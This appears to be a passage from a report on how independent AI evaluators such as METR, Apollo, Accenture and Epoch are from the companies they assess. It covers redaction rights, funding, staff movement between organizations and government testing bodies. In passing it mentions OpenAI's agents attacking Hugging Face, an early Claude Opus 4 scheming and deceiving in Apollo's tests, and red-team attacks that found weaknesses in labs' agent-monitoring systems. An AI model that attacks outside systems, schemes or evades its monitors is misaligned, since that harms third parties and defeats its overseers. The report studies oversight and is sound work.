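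METR itself pointed out these limits and admitted that it needed good relationships with the companies. A reader of the summary on Substack commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That is probably true of most single studies, although a company under political pressure may badly need a credible outsider. METR called the project a pilot and tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. It wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future assessments.

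### Anthropic's veto and the embedded team

Anthropic still had a veto over one METR review published in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August risk report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated the review, but weaker evidence about the veto's effect, because reviewers who know about a veto may write more cautiously from the start.

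Besides Anthropic's managers, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, may request outside review of its risk reports. The Trust had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The October reviewers expected different terms in future. Anthropic had announced such terms five days earlier, when it said it had begun giving a METR team access close to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic. They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them and can only require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information.

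Anthropic wants evaluators inside the company because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information might help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training.

Inside access also lets an evaluator look for things that a company left out of its report, perhaps because nobody there had noticed them. Earlier in the year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had proposed the project. METR could not have done this with an ordinary account, and someone reviewing only Anthropic's written argument might never have asked whether such vulnerabilities existed.

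Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise, own no shares in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but six of its staff now work on Anthropic's equipment and could not easily continue if Anthropic took it back. It is hard to say whether METR still counts as independent. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

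### The redacted November assessment

METR's most ambitious study of a single company began before Anthropic announced the embedded team. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

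METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates on which those models became available to most Anthropic staff. The dates are useful because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it, and the company may never release it, so someone who watches only product launches will date Anthropic's progress wrongly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

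METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team held this view. METR said it would not have been surprised if the pace were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one.

The published part of the case relies heavily on an index that combines results from many benchmarks, which Anthropic adapted from one Epoch AI designed. Scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident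 that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had made the milder claim that AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

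METR's headline does not directly contradict this, because it compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace. Suppose Anthropic used to improve its models by 1 unit a month and now improves them by 2. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 units. AI would then make progress

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast.

The real figure could be higher, because AI already helped somewhat in the earlier period. But on this simple reading, Anthropic's public statement and METR's conclusion can both be true.

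Anthropic and METR differ more clearly over how Anthropic described its own evidence. In the private version of the August report, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public wording left out that doubt. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." Anthropic probably chose its wording because a threshold depended on whether the figure reached two.

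Anthropic has an early warning level for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed that level. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment and Anthropic's policy. She wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

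Under its agreement with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it has over the embedded team. METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions." Readers therefore can't verify the conclusions for themselves. For example, the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration was redacted, and METR reported only that it saw no obvious ones.

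The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended on what it had removed. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is an improvement over the 2023 pilots, when METR would have needed permission to disclose even that much. METR also explained that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. The redactions therefore probably don't hide one decisive number.

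Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A redacted passage could both help a competitor and make a race more dangerous, so Anthropic has a commercial and a safety reason to remove it. Outsiders can't tell which one led to the redaction. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

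*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued against this kind of arrangement six weeks earlier. Cotra writes that AI companies do not make standardized claims about safety, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the companies wrongly assumes that there are settled claims to check. A financial auditor can give a short verdict because everyone knows what rules the accounts should follow, but an AI evaluator's short verdict contains much more personal judgment. Other researchers can't develop better rules without seeing the evidence behind that verdict.

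This is the strongest objection to the November terms, but it doesn't mean Anthropic should have had no right to redact, because without that right it would probably have shown METR much less. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report at all. He suggested that Congress ask to see the full version, which would require legal power that METR lacks.

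### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

The terms were much more restrictive when METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in August 2026. OpenAI chose the investigators, excluded the agents' earlier spread through its own network from the investigation, and withheld the model largely responsible for the attack. The investigators worked from the agents' surviving logs.

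OpenAI therefore exercised its most important control before anyone had written a report, by limiting what METR and Redwood could examine. They could report that the limit existed, but not what they would have found beyond it. An evaluator may be able to mention or describe a redaction, but if a company rules a subject out in advance, the evaluator may know too little about it to say what is missing.

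METR accurately calls its work a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. That scope is narrower than most people would want after such an incident. It doesn't cover why OpenAI took a week to notice, which concerns the company's managers and security staff more than its models.

The three researchers also spent only six days at OpenAI, or 18 person-days. The November assessment at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 137 person-days, more than seven times as much. The researchers may have done more work on the OpenAI case elsewhere, and a single attack is a smaller subject than a company's entire research program. Even so, six days is very little time to discover that the company's explanation is incomplete.

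In a list published on July 28, METR had already set out the questions it thought outside researchers should answer after an incident, the access they might need, and how they should share their findings. But when a company asks an evaluator for help, the evaluator can only accept the terms offered or decline, in which case someone else may do the work or it may not be done at all.

OpenAI later allowed a more open-ended test. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its models for misbehavior. The two found several new vulnerabilities.

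### When the company pays

METR takes no money from the AI companies with which it has agreements. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) linked the deal to growing pressure on AI developers from regulators, companies and researchers.

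Anthropic acknowledged that embedded evaluation had no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled funding system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it believes pooled or government funding would be better. In a pooled system, several companies would pay into one fund, so no evaluator would have to please any one company to get paid.

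Accenture appears well protected against pressure from Anthropic. If Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in equal parts over five years, each year's payment would be about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. Accenture could lose that contract with little harm, while a small evaluator that lost it might close.

Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. It helps companies and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two firms announced a joint business group, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A damaging report on Claude could make it harder for Accenture to sell its own services. Anthropic's rule against financial dependence deals well with evaluators that need the fee, but less well with an evaluator that has little need for the fee and also profits when customers trust the product.

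Apollo Research also charges companies for its work, under its published conflict-of-interest rules. If a company stops working with METR, METR loses access, but a paid evaluator would lose both access and income. Having several customers helps, unless one company's complaint worries the others.

Developers often include an evaluator's results in the safety document they publish with a new model, so the company decides how much space the results get and what surrounds them. Unfavorable results do sometimes appear. In May 2025, Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo's advice not to release an early version, which had shown high rates of scheming and deception in Apollo's tests. Anthropic released a later version. Readers learned about the advice because Anthropic chose to print it, whereas METR's recent agreements let METR publish under its own name.

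### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A contract can hide the payment itself, as happened with Epoch AI and OpenAI. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original and very difficult mathematics problems. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. That day Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

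OpenAI commissioned the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of them and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this access. Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch co-founder, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI's agreement not to train its models on the problems was only verbal.

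The secrecy was arguably more damaging than the funding. Good mathematics problems are expensive, and an AI company is an obvious customer for them. If Epoch had disclosed the arrangement in November, mathematicians could have refused to contribute, and readers could have treated o3's score with caution. Instead, both groups learned about the conflict of interest after the score made headlines. Some people then suspected cheating, though there was no good evidence of it. Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed OpenAI's result, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

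When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing time or better tools, and that the two tests used different selections of problems. The released version also differed from the one OpenAI had announced. Still, OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and published a much higher score on it than Epoch could reproduce with the public model.

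Epoch afterwards promised to tell contributors more clearly at the outset about funding and access to data. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When Epoch added 48 harder problems in 2025, it gave OpenAI access to 28 and held back 20. If an OpenAI model did much better on the 28 than on the 20, Epoch would have reason to suspect that the model had benefited from seeing them. This is a far better safeguard than a verbal promise, although the comparison uses too few problems to reveal a slight advantage.

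### Many companies, few evaluators

The same evaluators appear in almost all of these agreements. METR has worked with five AI companies, and Apollo Research with all the major labs. SecureBio has tested early models for OpenAI and is now one of Anthropic's evaluators. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate its agents, and both later tested its monitoring system.

This concentration benefits the companies and the public, because an evaluator that has worked inside several companies knows what good practice looks like and can spot when one of them lacks it. But the evaluator has to keep each company's secrets from the others. METR's policy (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and covers information about its funding and its relationships with labs as well as about models. If METR learned at one company about a danger that another had overlooked, it might need the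 first company's consent to warn the second.

METR's recent work also focuses heavily on Anthropic. In 2026 it published at least seven reviews, tests or assessments about Anthropic alone, compared with three about OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in the joint Frontier Risk Report. These counts reflect which companies offered access, not which ones most needed scrutiny. METR has said that companies' willingness to share information limits this kind of work more than its own capacity does. If Anthropic ended its agreements, METR would lose the source of most of its recent company-specific work, and Anthropic would no longer have its most experienced outside critic.

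The table compares the main arrangements. Where no more specific terms are known, the last column reflects the assumption that either side can leave, because no law requires a company to keep a particular evaluator.

| Evaluator | Who pays | What it sees | Who can redact | Who can block | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-4 and Claude pilots, 2023 | METR's donors | Early versions of the models | The company | The company | Either side |
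| METR, Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | METR's donors | Internal models, their reasoning and private information | Each company, for its own information | Nobody | Any company, silently, until it approves its information |
| METR, misalignment review, October 2026 | METR's donors | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic, any part | Anthropic | Either side |
| METR, research assessment, November 2026 | METR's donors | Internal data and staff, but no use of unreleased models | Anthropic, any non-public information | Nobody, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | Either side |
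| METR, embedded team, since October 2026 | METR's donors | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Anthropic, certain sensitive information | Nobody | Either side |
| Accenture, embedded team | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | No standard yet | No standard yet | Either side |
| Apollo Research, commercial testing | The company tested | Unreleased models | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Either side |
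| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | OpenAI | Models' answers to its problems | OpenAI kept its own role secret until December 2024 | Nobody stopped Epoch's lower score for o3 | Either side |

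## Staff, board members and advisors who move between organizations

AI safety has few specialists, and over ten years one person may work for a grantmaker, an AI company, an evaluator and a government. After each move, they may still have friends at the old organization, own shares in it or hope to return. These ties can unintentionally bias their judgment, but most people who have them probably do honest work, so a documented tie is not evidence of misconduct. MIT's policy for researchers (2017) similarly treats a conflict of interest as a possibility of bias and relies on full and prompt disclosure to manage it.

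### How a personal tie can bias a judgment

Someone who moves from an AI company to an evaluator may have to judge systems that they helped build or that their friends still run. They may also own the company's shares, or have promised not to criticize it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign such promises, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Someone who left after a bitter disagreement may instead be biased against the company and read unclear evidence too harshly.

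Hoped-for employment is harder to detect, because there is no record of a job that someone would like to have in two years. Without falsifying anything, a researcher with that hope might choose a less confrontational project or drop a criticism that they could have defended with more work. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with the top AI labs, which makes leaving less tempting. But base salary doesn't include shares, which have made many Anthropic employees rich.

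Board members have formal duties to the organization, see its confidential information and share responsibility for its decisions. A company director who also worked for an evaluator could end up assessing a decision they had voted for. Unpaid advisors usually have weaker duties, but they may still want the organization to do well.

Married couples usually pool their money, so one spouse's shares give both a financial interest in the company. Friendship doesn't appear in financial records, and it may mainly affect trust, because people check a friend's explanation less carefully than a stranger's.

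### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic and METR

The best-known family tie in the field predates Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million for OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's public notice of the grant disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, both of whom were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

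The Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Nolan, they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Karnofsky, who is now married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, later joined the company and was one of four authors of its first report on the risk of sabotage by its own models (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*).

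METR reviewed Anthropic's report on its own safety, which Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, helped write. Three years earlier, Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy when it funded METR's predecessor. The grant is a weak reason to doubt METR's review, since it was old and METR has since called some of Anthropic's other evidence inadequate. The marriage matters more for the report itself, because it makes Anthropic's case for its own safety less convincing. An outside review is a sensible response.

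Joe Carlsmith worked full-time at Open Philanthropy from the beginning of 2019 until October 31, 2025. Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that his new job was to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that describes how Claude should behave. He showed the announcement to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it, but wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

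Carlsmith had led the team that investigated the beliefs about AI that informed Open Philanthropy's choice of causes. The team studied how soon advanced AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve and how it could cause a catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote the team's report on AI timelines and another on how AI could take over. Karnofsky summarized much of the research in a series of essays.

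Three people who shaped the largest funder's thinking about AI risk have gone on to Anthropic or to its most prominent outside evaluator. As at Constellation, shared ideas could lead all three organizations to overlook the same danger, and this risk wouldn't show up in a list of donors.

Carlsmith's account also gives some reassurance, because the team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow its reasoning and point out errors even if they didn't trust its staff. Publishing an argument lets outsiders test it in this way, which they can't do with a private conversation. But Carlsmith acknowledged that most of the intended audience would never read the reports that closely.

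His move also led to an online argument about paying safety staff in shares. One critic thought that people who help decide whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if they conclude that it isn't. Others worried that if companies paid safety staff less, strong researchers would work on making models more powerful instead. Both concerns are reasonable, and a company could address them together by paying safety staff the same total amount with less of it in shares, although the staff would then gain less if the company did very well.

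### From AI companies to METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026. Two weeks later, he announced in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that he would join METR. He argued that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research at about the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). METR now lists both men among its technical staff.

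METR's founder, Beth Barnes, made a similar move years earlier. She had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, as Filan (2024) notes in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*.

Benton's public criticism makes it hard to believe that he went to METR to protect his former employer. But Anthropic could object that he had judged the industry before he began evaluating it. METR can answer both concerns by having someone else draw its conclusions about Anthropic. METR's October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report did not list Benton among its three authors. That may have been deliberate, or he may have arrived too late to take part.

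Support staff move between organizations as well. Josh Jacobson, a former member of METR's operations staff, has also worked for Anthropic, FAR.AI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, among others, and on a grant from funders including Open Philanthropy, according to his METR page. People in such jobs rarely decide the conclusions of an evaluation, but they may handle confidential information and know staff at many organizations. They can also spread good administrative habits, which small nonprofits often need.

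### Paul Christiano's career

Christiano has worked for, advised or helped oversee more parts of the field than almost anyone. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and he then founded the Alignment Research Center. In 2023 the center's evaluation team tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic named Christiano a trustee the same year. His formal link to the team ended that December, when it left the center and became METR.

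In April 2024 Paul Christiano gave up the trusteeship to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. His job there was to design and run tests of frontier models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano* page. He was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI in September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. He also joined the board committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

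Christiano will recuse himself from all of CAISI's work on OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation says he will also stay out of all CAISI's model evaluations. This second restriction makes sense because a harsh test of a rival's model could help OpenAI. But CAISI's predecessor hired him to test models, so avoiding the conflict means the agency loses much of what made him valuable.

OpenAI gains a director who understands the technical problems and has government experience. If he persuades the committee to delay a dangerous model, the benefit could far outweigh CAISI's loss of expertise. Outsiders may find this hard to judge because they usually learn little about what a board committee discusses.

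### The trustees who help choose Anthropic's board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint members of the company's board and advises its leaders on major decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, in which the Trust would elect a growing share of the directors, reaching a majority within four years. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

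According to Anthropic, the trustees own no shares in the company, don't share in its profits, and receive pay only for their time and service. This removes the most direct financial conflict. But most trustees have had other jobs, and those jobs closely connected the first trustees to the rest of the field.

| Trustee | Other position | Service on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Clinton Health Access Initiative | Initial trustee, now chair |
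| Jason Matheny | RAND | Initial trustee, left December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | Initial trustee, left April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a global health charity | Initial trustee, no longer listed |
| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures US | Initial trustee, no longer listed |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security | Current trustee |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | Current trustee |
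| Ben Bernanke | Brookings Institution, former Federal Reserve chair | Current trustee, appointed 2026 |

RAND and the Alignment Research Center both received money from Open Philanthropy, and Effective Ventures hosted two grantmakers. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. A trustee could therefore own no Anthropic shares and still run an organization that relied partly on an Anthropic shareholder. There is no sign that this affected the Trust's decisions, but the rule against owning shares would not have prevented it.

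Some trustees dealt with possible conflicts of interest by leaving. Matheny resigned to avoid any conflict with RAND's policy work, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong. Christiano left for a government job that involved testing companies' models.

The current trustees come mainly from economics, law, national security and global health, and seem less closely tied to AI safety's donors and evaluators than the first trustees were. But the Trust lost its only technical alignment researcher when Christiano left, so the trustees may now rely more on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators to explain technical risks. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the company retains some influence because the trustees consult it when they choose new ones.

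### A shared way into the field

Many researchers enter AI safety through the same few programs. Graduates of MATS have joined both AI companies and the organizations that test their models. Marius Hobbhahn went through MATS before he helped found Apollo Research, which he leads. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own fellowships.

MATS mentors come from several kinds of organization, including companies and government. MATS's *Paul Christiano* page lists him under his position at CAISI. Another mentor, Michael Chen, advises the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services on safety incidents and other risks from frontier AI, according to his MATS page. A newcomer could learn from a government official, take a job at an AI company and later meet the same official in an investigation.

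A mentor often writes a student's first references and suggests their first research question. The student may then find it awkward to criticize the mentor's employer, and may not think of questions the mentor never asked. Still, a beginner learns more from someone who has worked on frontier models than from someone who has only read about them.

MATS has grown quickly, mostly with money from one source. Cash donations to MATS more than tripled in 2025, from about $6.2 million in 2024, according to its published figures. The share from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures rose from 65 percent to 96 percent, though the 2024 share was about 85 percent excluding transfers from MATS's former fiscal sponsor. If Coefficient stopped funding MATS, companies and evaluators could have fewer trained people to hire a year or two later.

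Company fellowships could make up part of the loss. But if they became the main route into the field, most new evaluators would start their careers at a company they might later have to test.

### METR's conflict of interest policy

METR describes accurate and impartial assessments of companies as its highest priority. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose in each assessment any that remain. It also publishes its full conflict of interest policy, so readers can compare its conduct with its rules. A former employee has recalled that the policy used to be an internal document, which new hires could not read before they signed their offers.

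Owning shares is the easiest conflict of interest to define. Apollo Research and Anthropic both want to keep shareholders out of evaluations. But someone who left Anthropic shortly before it went public may be unable to sell their shares until spring 2027 because of the lock-up. An evaluator that hires such a person has to keep them away from Anthropic's models until they can sell, or accept the conflict and disclose it.

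Recusal works well in a large organization but can leave a small one with too few qualified reviewers. METR lists 27 technical staff. If only six of them understood how a particular company trains its models, and four of those six used to work there, recusing the four would leave two people to do the hardest part of the review.

Personal relationships are even harder to disclose. METR candidly states that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, but readers can't tell whether a particular author is friends with the person whose work they are reviewing. Naming every friendship would invade people's privacy. METR could instead say how many of an assessment's authors have close ties to the company, and whether someone without such ties checked the conclusions.

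### How the rules for auditors compare

American law is much more specific about the accountants who audit public companies. The main rules come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

| Tie | Rule for financial auditors | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | The firm, the audit team, and the team's spouses and dependents may not own any of the client's shares directly | Some evaluators and companies set their own rules |
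| Family | No close relative of an audit team member may hold a job at the client that influences its accounts | No common rule |
| Moving from client to auditor | The person must stay out of any audit covering a period when they worked for the client | No common rule |
| Moving from auditor to client | If an audit team member takes a senior financial job at the client within about a year, the firm cannot do the audit | No common rule |
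| Long service | The lead partner must leave the audit after five years and stay away for another five | No common rule |

Under the rule on moving from client to auditor, Benton could eventually help review Anthropic. He would have to stay out of any review covering the period when he worked there, including any review of the August 2026 risk report.

The cooling-off rule for auditors who join a client would suit AI evaluation less well, because it penalizes the audit firm. Under that rule, if a METR reviewer took a senior risk job at Anthropic, METR would have to stop reviewing the company for a time. Anthropic could then remove its most experienced outside critic by hiring one person. With so few evaluators in the field, restricting the person who moves would be safer, for example by barring them from dealing with their old colleagues for a year.

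Regulators also find friendships difficult to deal with, and the table does not cover them. But auditors must also meet a general standard that bars ties that would make a reasonable investor doubt their impartiality. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two of its partners. One had become close friends with a client's chief financial officer, and the other had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer.

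### Why evaluators hire company staff anyway

Accounting firms can follow strict rules on conflicts of interest because they employ hundreds of thousands of people and can usually replace an accountant who has a conflict. AI evaluators don't have such replacements. Barnes has called hiring excellent researchers and engineers METR's central constraint, and few people outside AI companies know in detail how those companies train their models. Anthropic, with more than 5,000 employees, could hire METR's entire technical staff and grow by only about half a percent.

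A ban on former company employees would have excluded Barnes, Benton and Engels from METR. It would have made METR look more independent, but it would also have made METR less able to notice a misleading answer. A former employee may know which logs a company keeps, which tests its staff distrust, and what an innocent-sounding phrase in a risk report omits.

People who leave a company for an evaluator may also be unusually willing to criticize it. Benton made his concerns public before he started at METR, and he probably gave up substantial pay. But such departures are weak evidence about evaluators who hope to move the other way. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has no reason to announce it, and may not have admitted it to themselves.

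Evaluators can use an insider's knowledge without giving that person the final say. A former employee can explain how a company's monitoring works and suggest where to look for weaknesses. A colleague with no recent tie to the company can then decide how serious those weaknesses are. This takes more staff time, and a group of 27 may sometimes struggle to find a colleague who has both the expertise and no recent tie.

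## Government evaluation bodies

Governments raise their own money and can pass laws, so a public testing body could keep working if philanthropic funding ran out or a company stopped cooperating with nonprofits. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have such a body. The British body has about eight times the budget of the American one, but only the European one can legally demand access to a model.

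### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's science department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI's is roughly $80 million. In October the British government announced another £120 million (about $161 million) for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, that money would raise AISI's annual budget by about two-thirds. AISI said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, roughly four times as many as METR has now.

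AISI tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It needs companies' agreement to do so because British law gives it no power to demand a model. On November 30, Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence. Burnham replied by describing his conversations with AI companies, according to the transcript in Byrne's (2026) *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks, but for now this is a principle for international talks.

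The AI Security Institute (AISI) can do some of its work with little cooperation from companies. For example, it recently compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models and found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

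AISI can also give ministers bad news. On November 29 its directors wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them," though they remained highly uncertain. They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations," according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government published the letter the next day. But the warning was about the whole industry, and publishing a damaging result about one company would be a harder test of AISI's independence, because that company could then stop giving AISI access to its models.

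### The US center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the US Commerce Department. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the federal government recently adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). CAISSI's annual budget is $10 million, which would pay for 40 employees at $250,000 each and leave nothing for computing. METR raised about seven times that amount in commitments over six months.

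CAISI has no power to demand models either. It has a role in the administration's voluntary plan for testing models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told national security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. If a model passes a secret threshold, the government asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to selected "trusted partners." That maximum is longer than the one week SecureBio had with early versions of GPT-5.5. But the classified tests cover hacking, so they would not show whether a model schemes against its users.

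The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. The administration finalized its testing framework on August 3 without disclosing the document or its metrics, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

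The center used to publish reports on what leading models could do, but by June the administration had reportedly told it to stop (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of AI risks in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Meta bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025, so one of the center's few recent contributions to public knowledge came through a company partly owned by an AI developer.

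### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers must document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk," which regulators presume when its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

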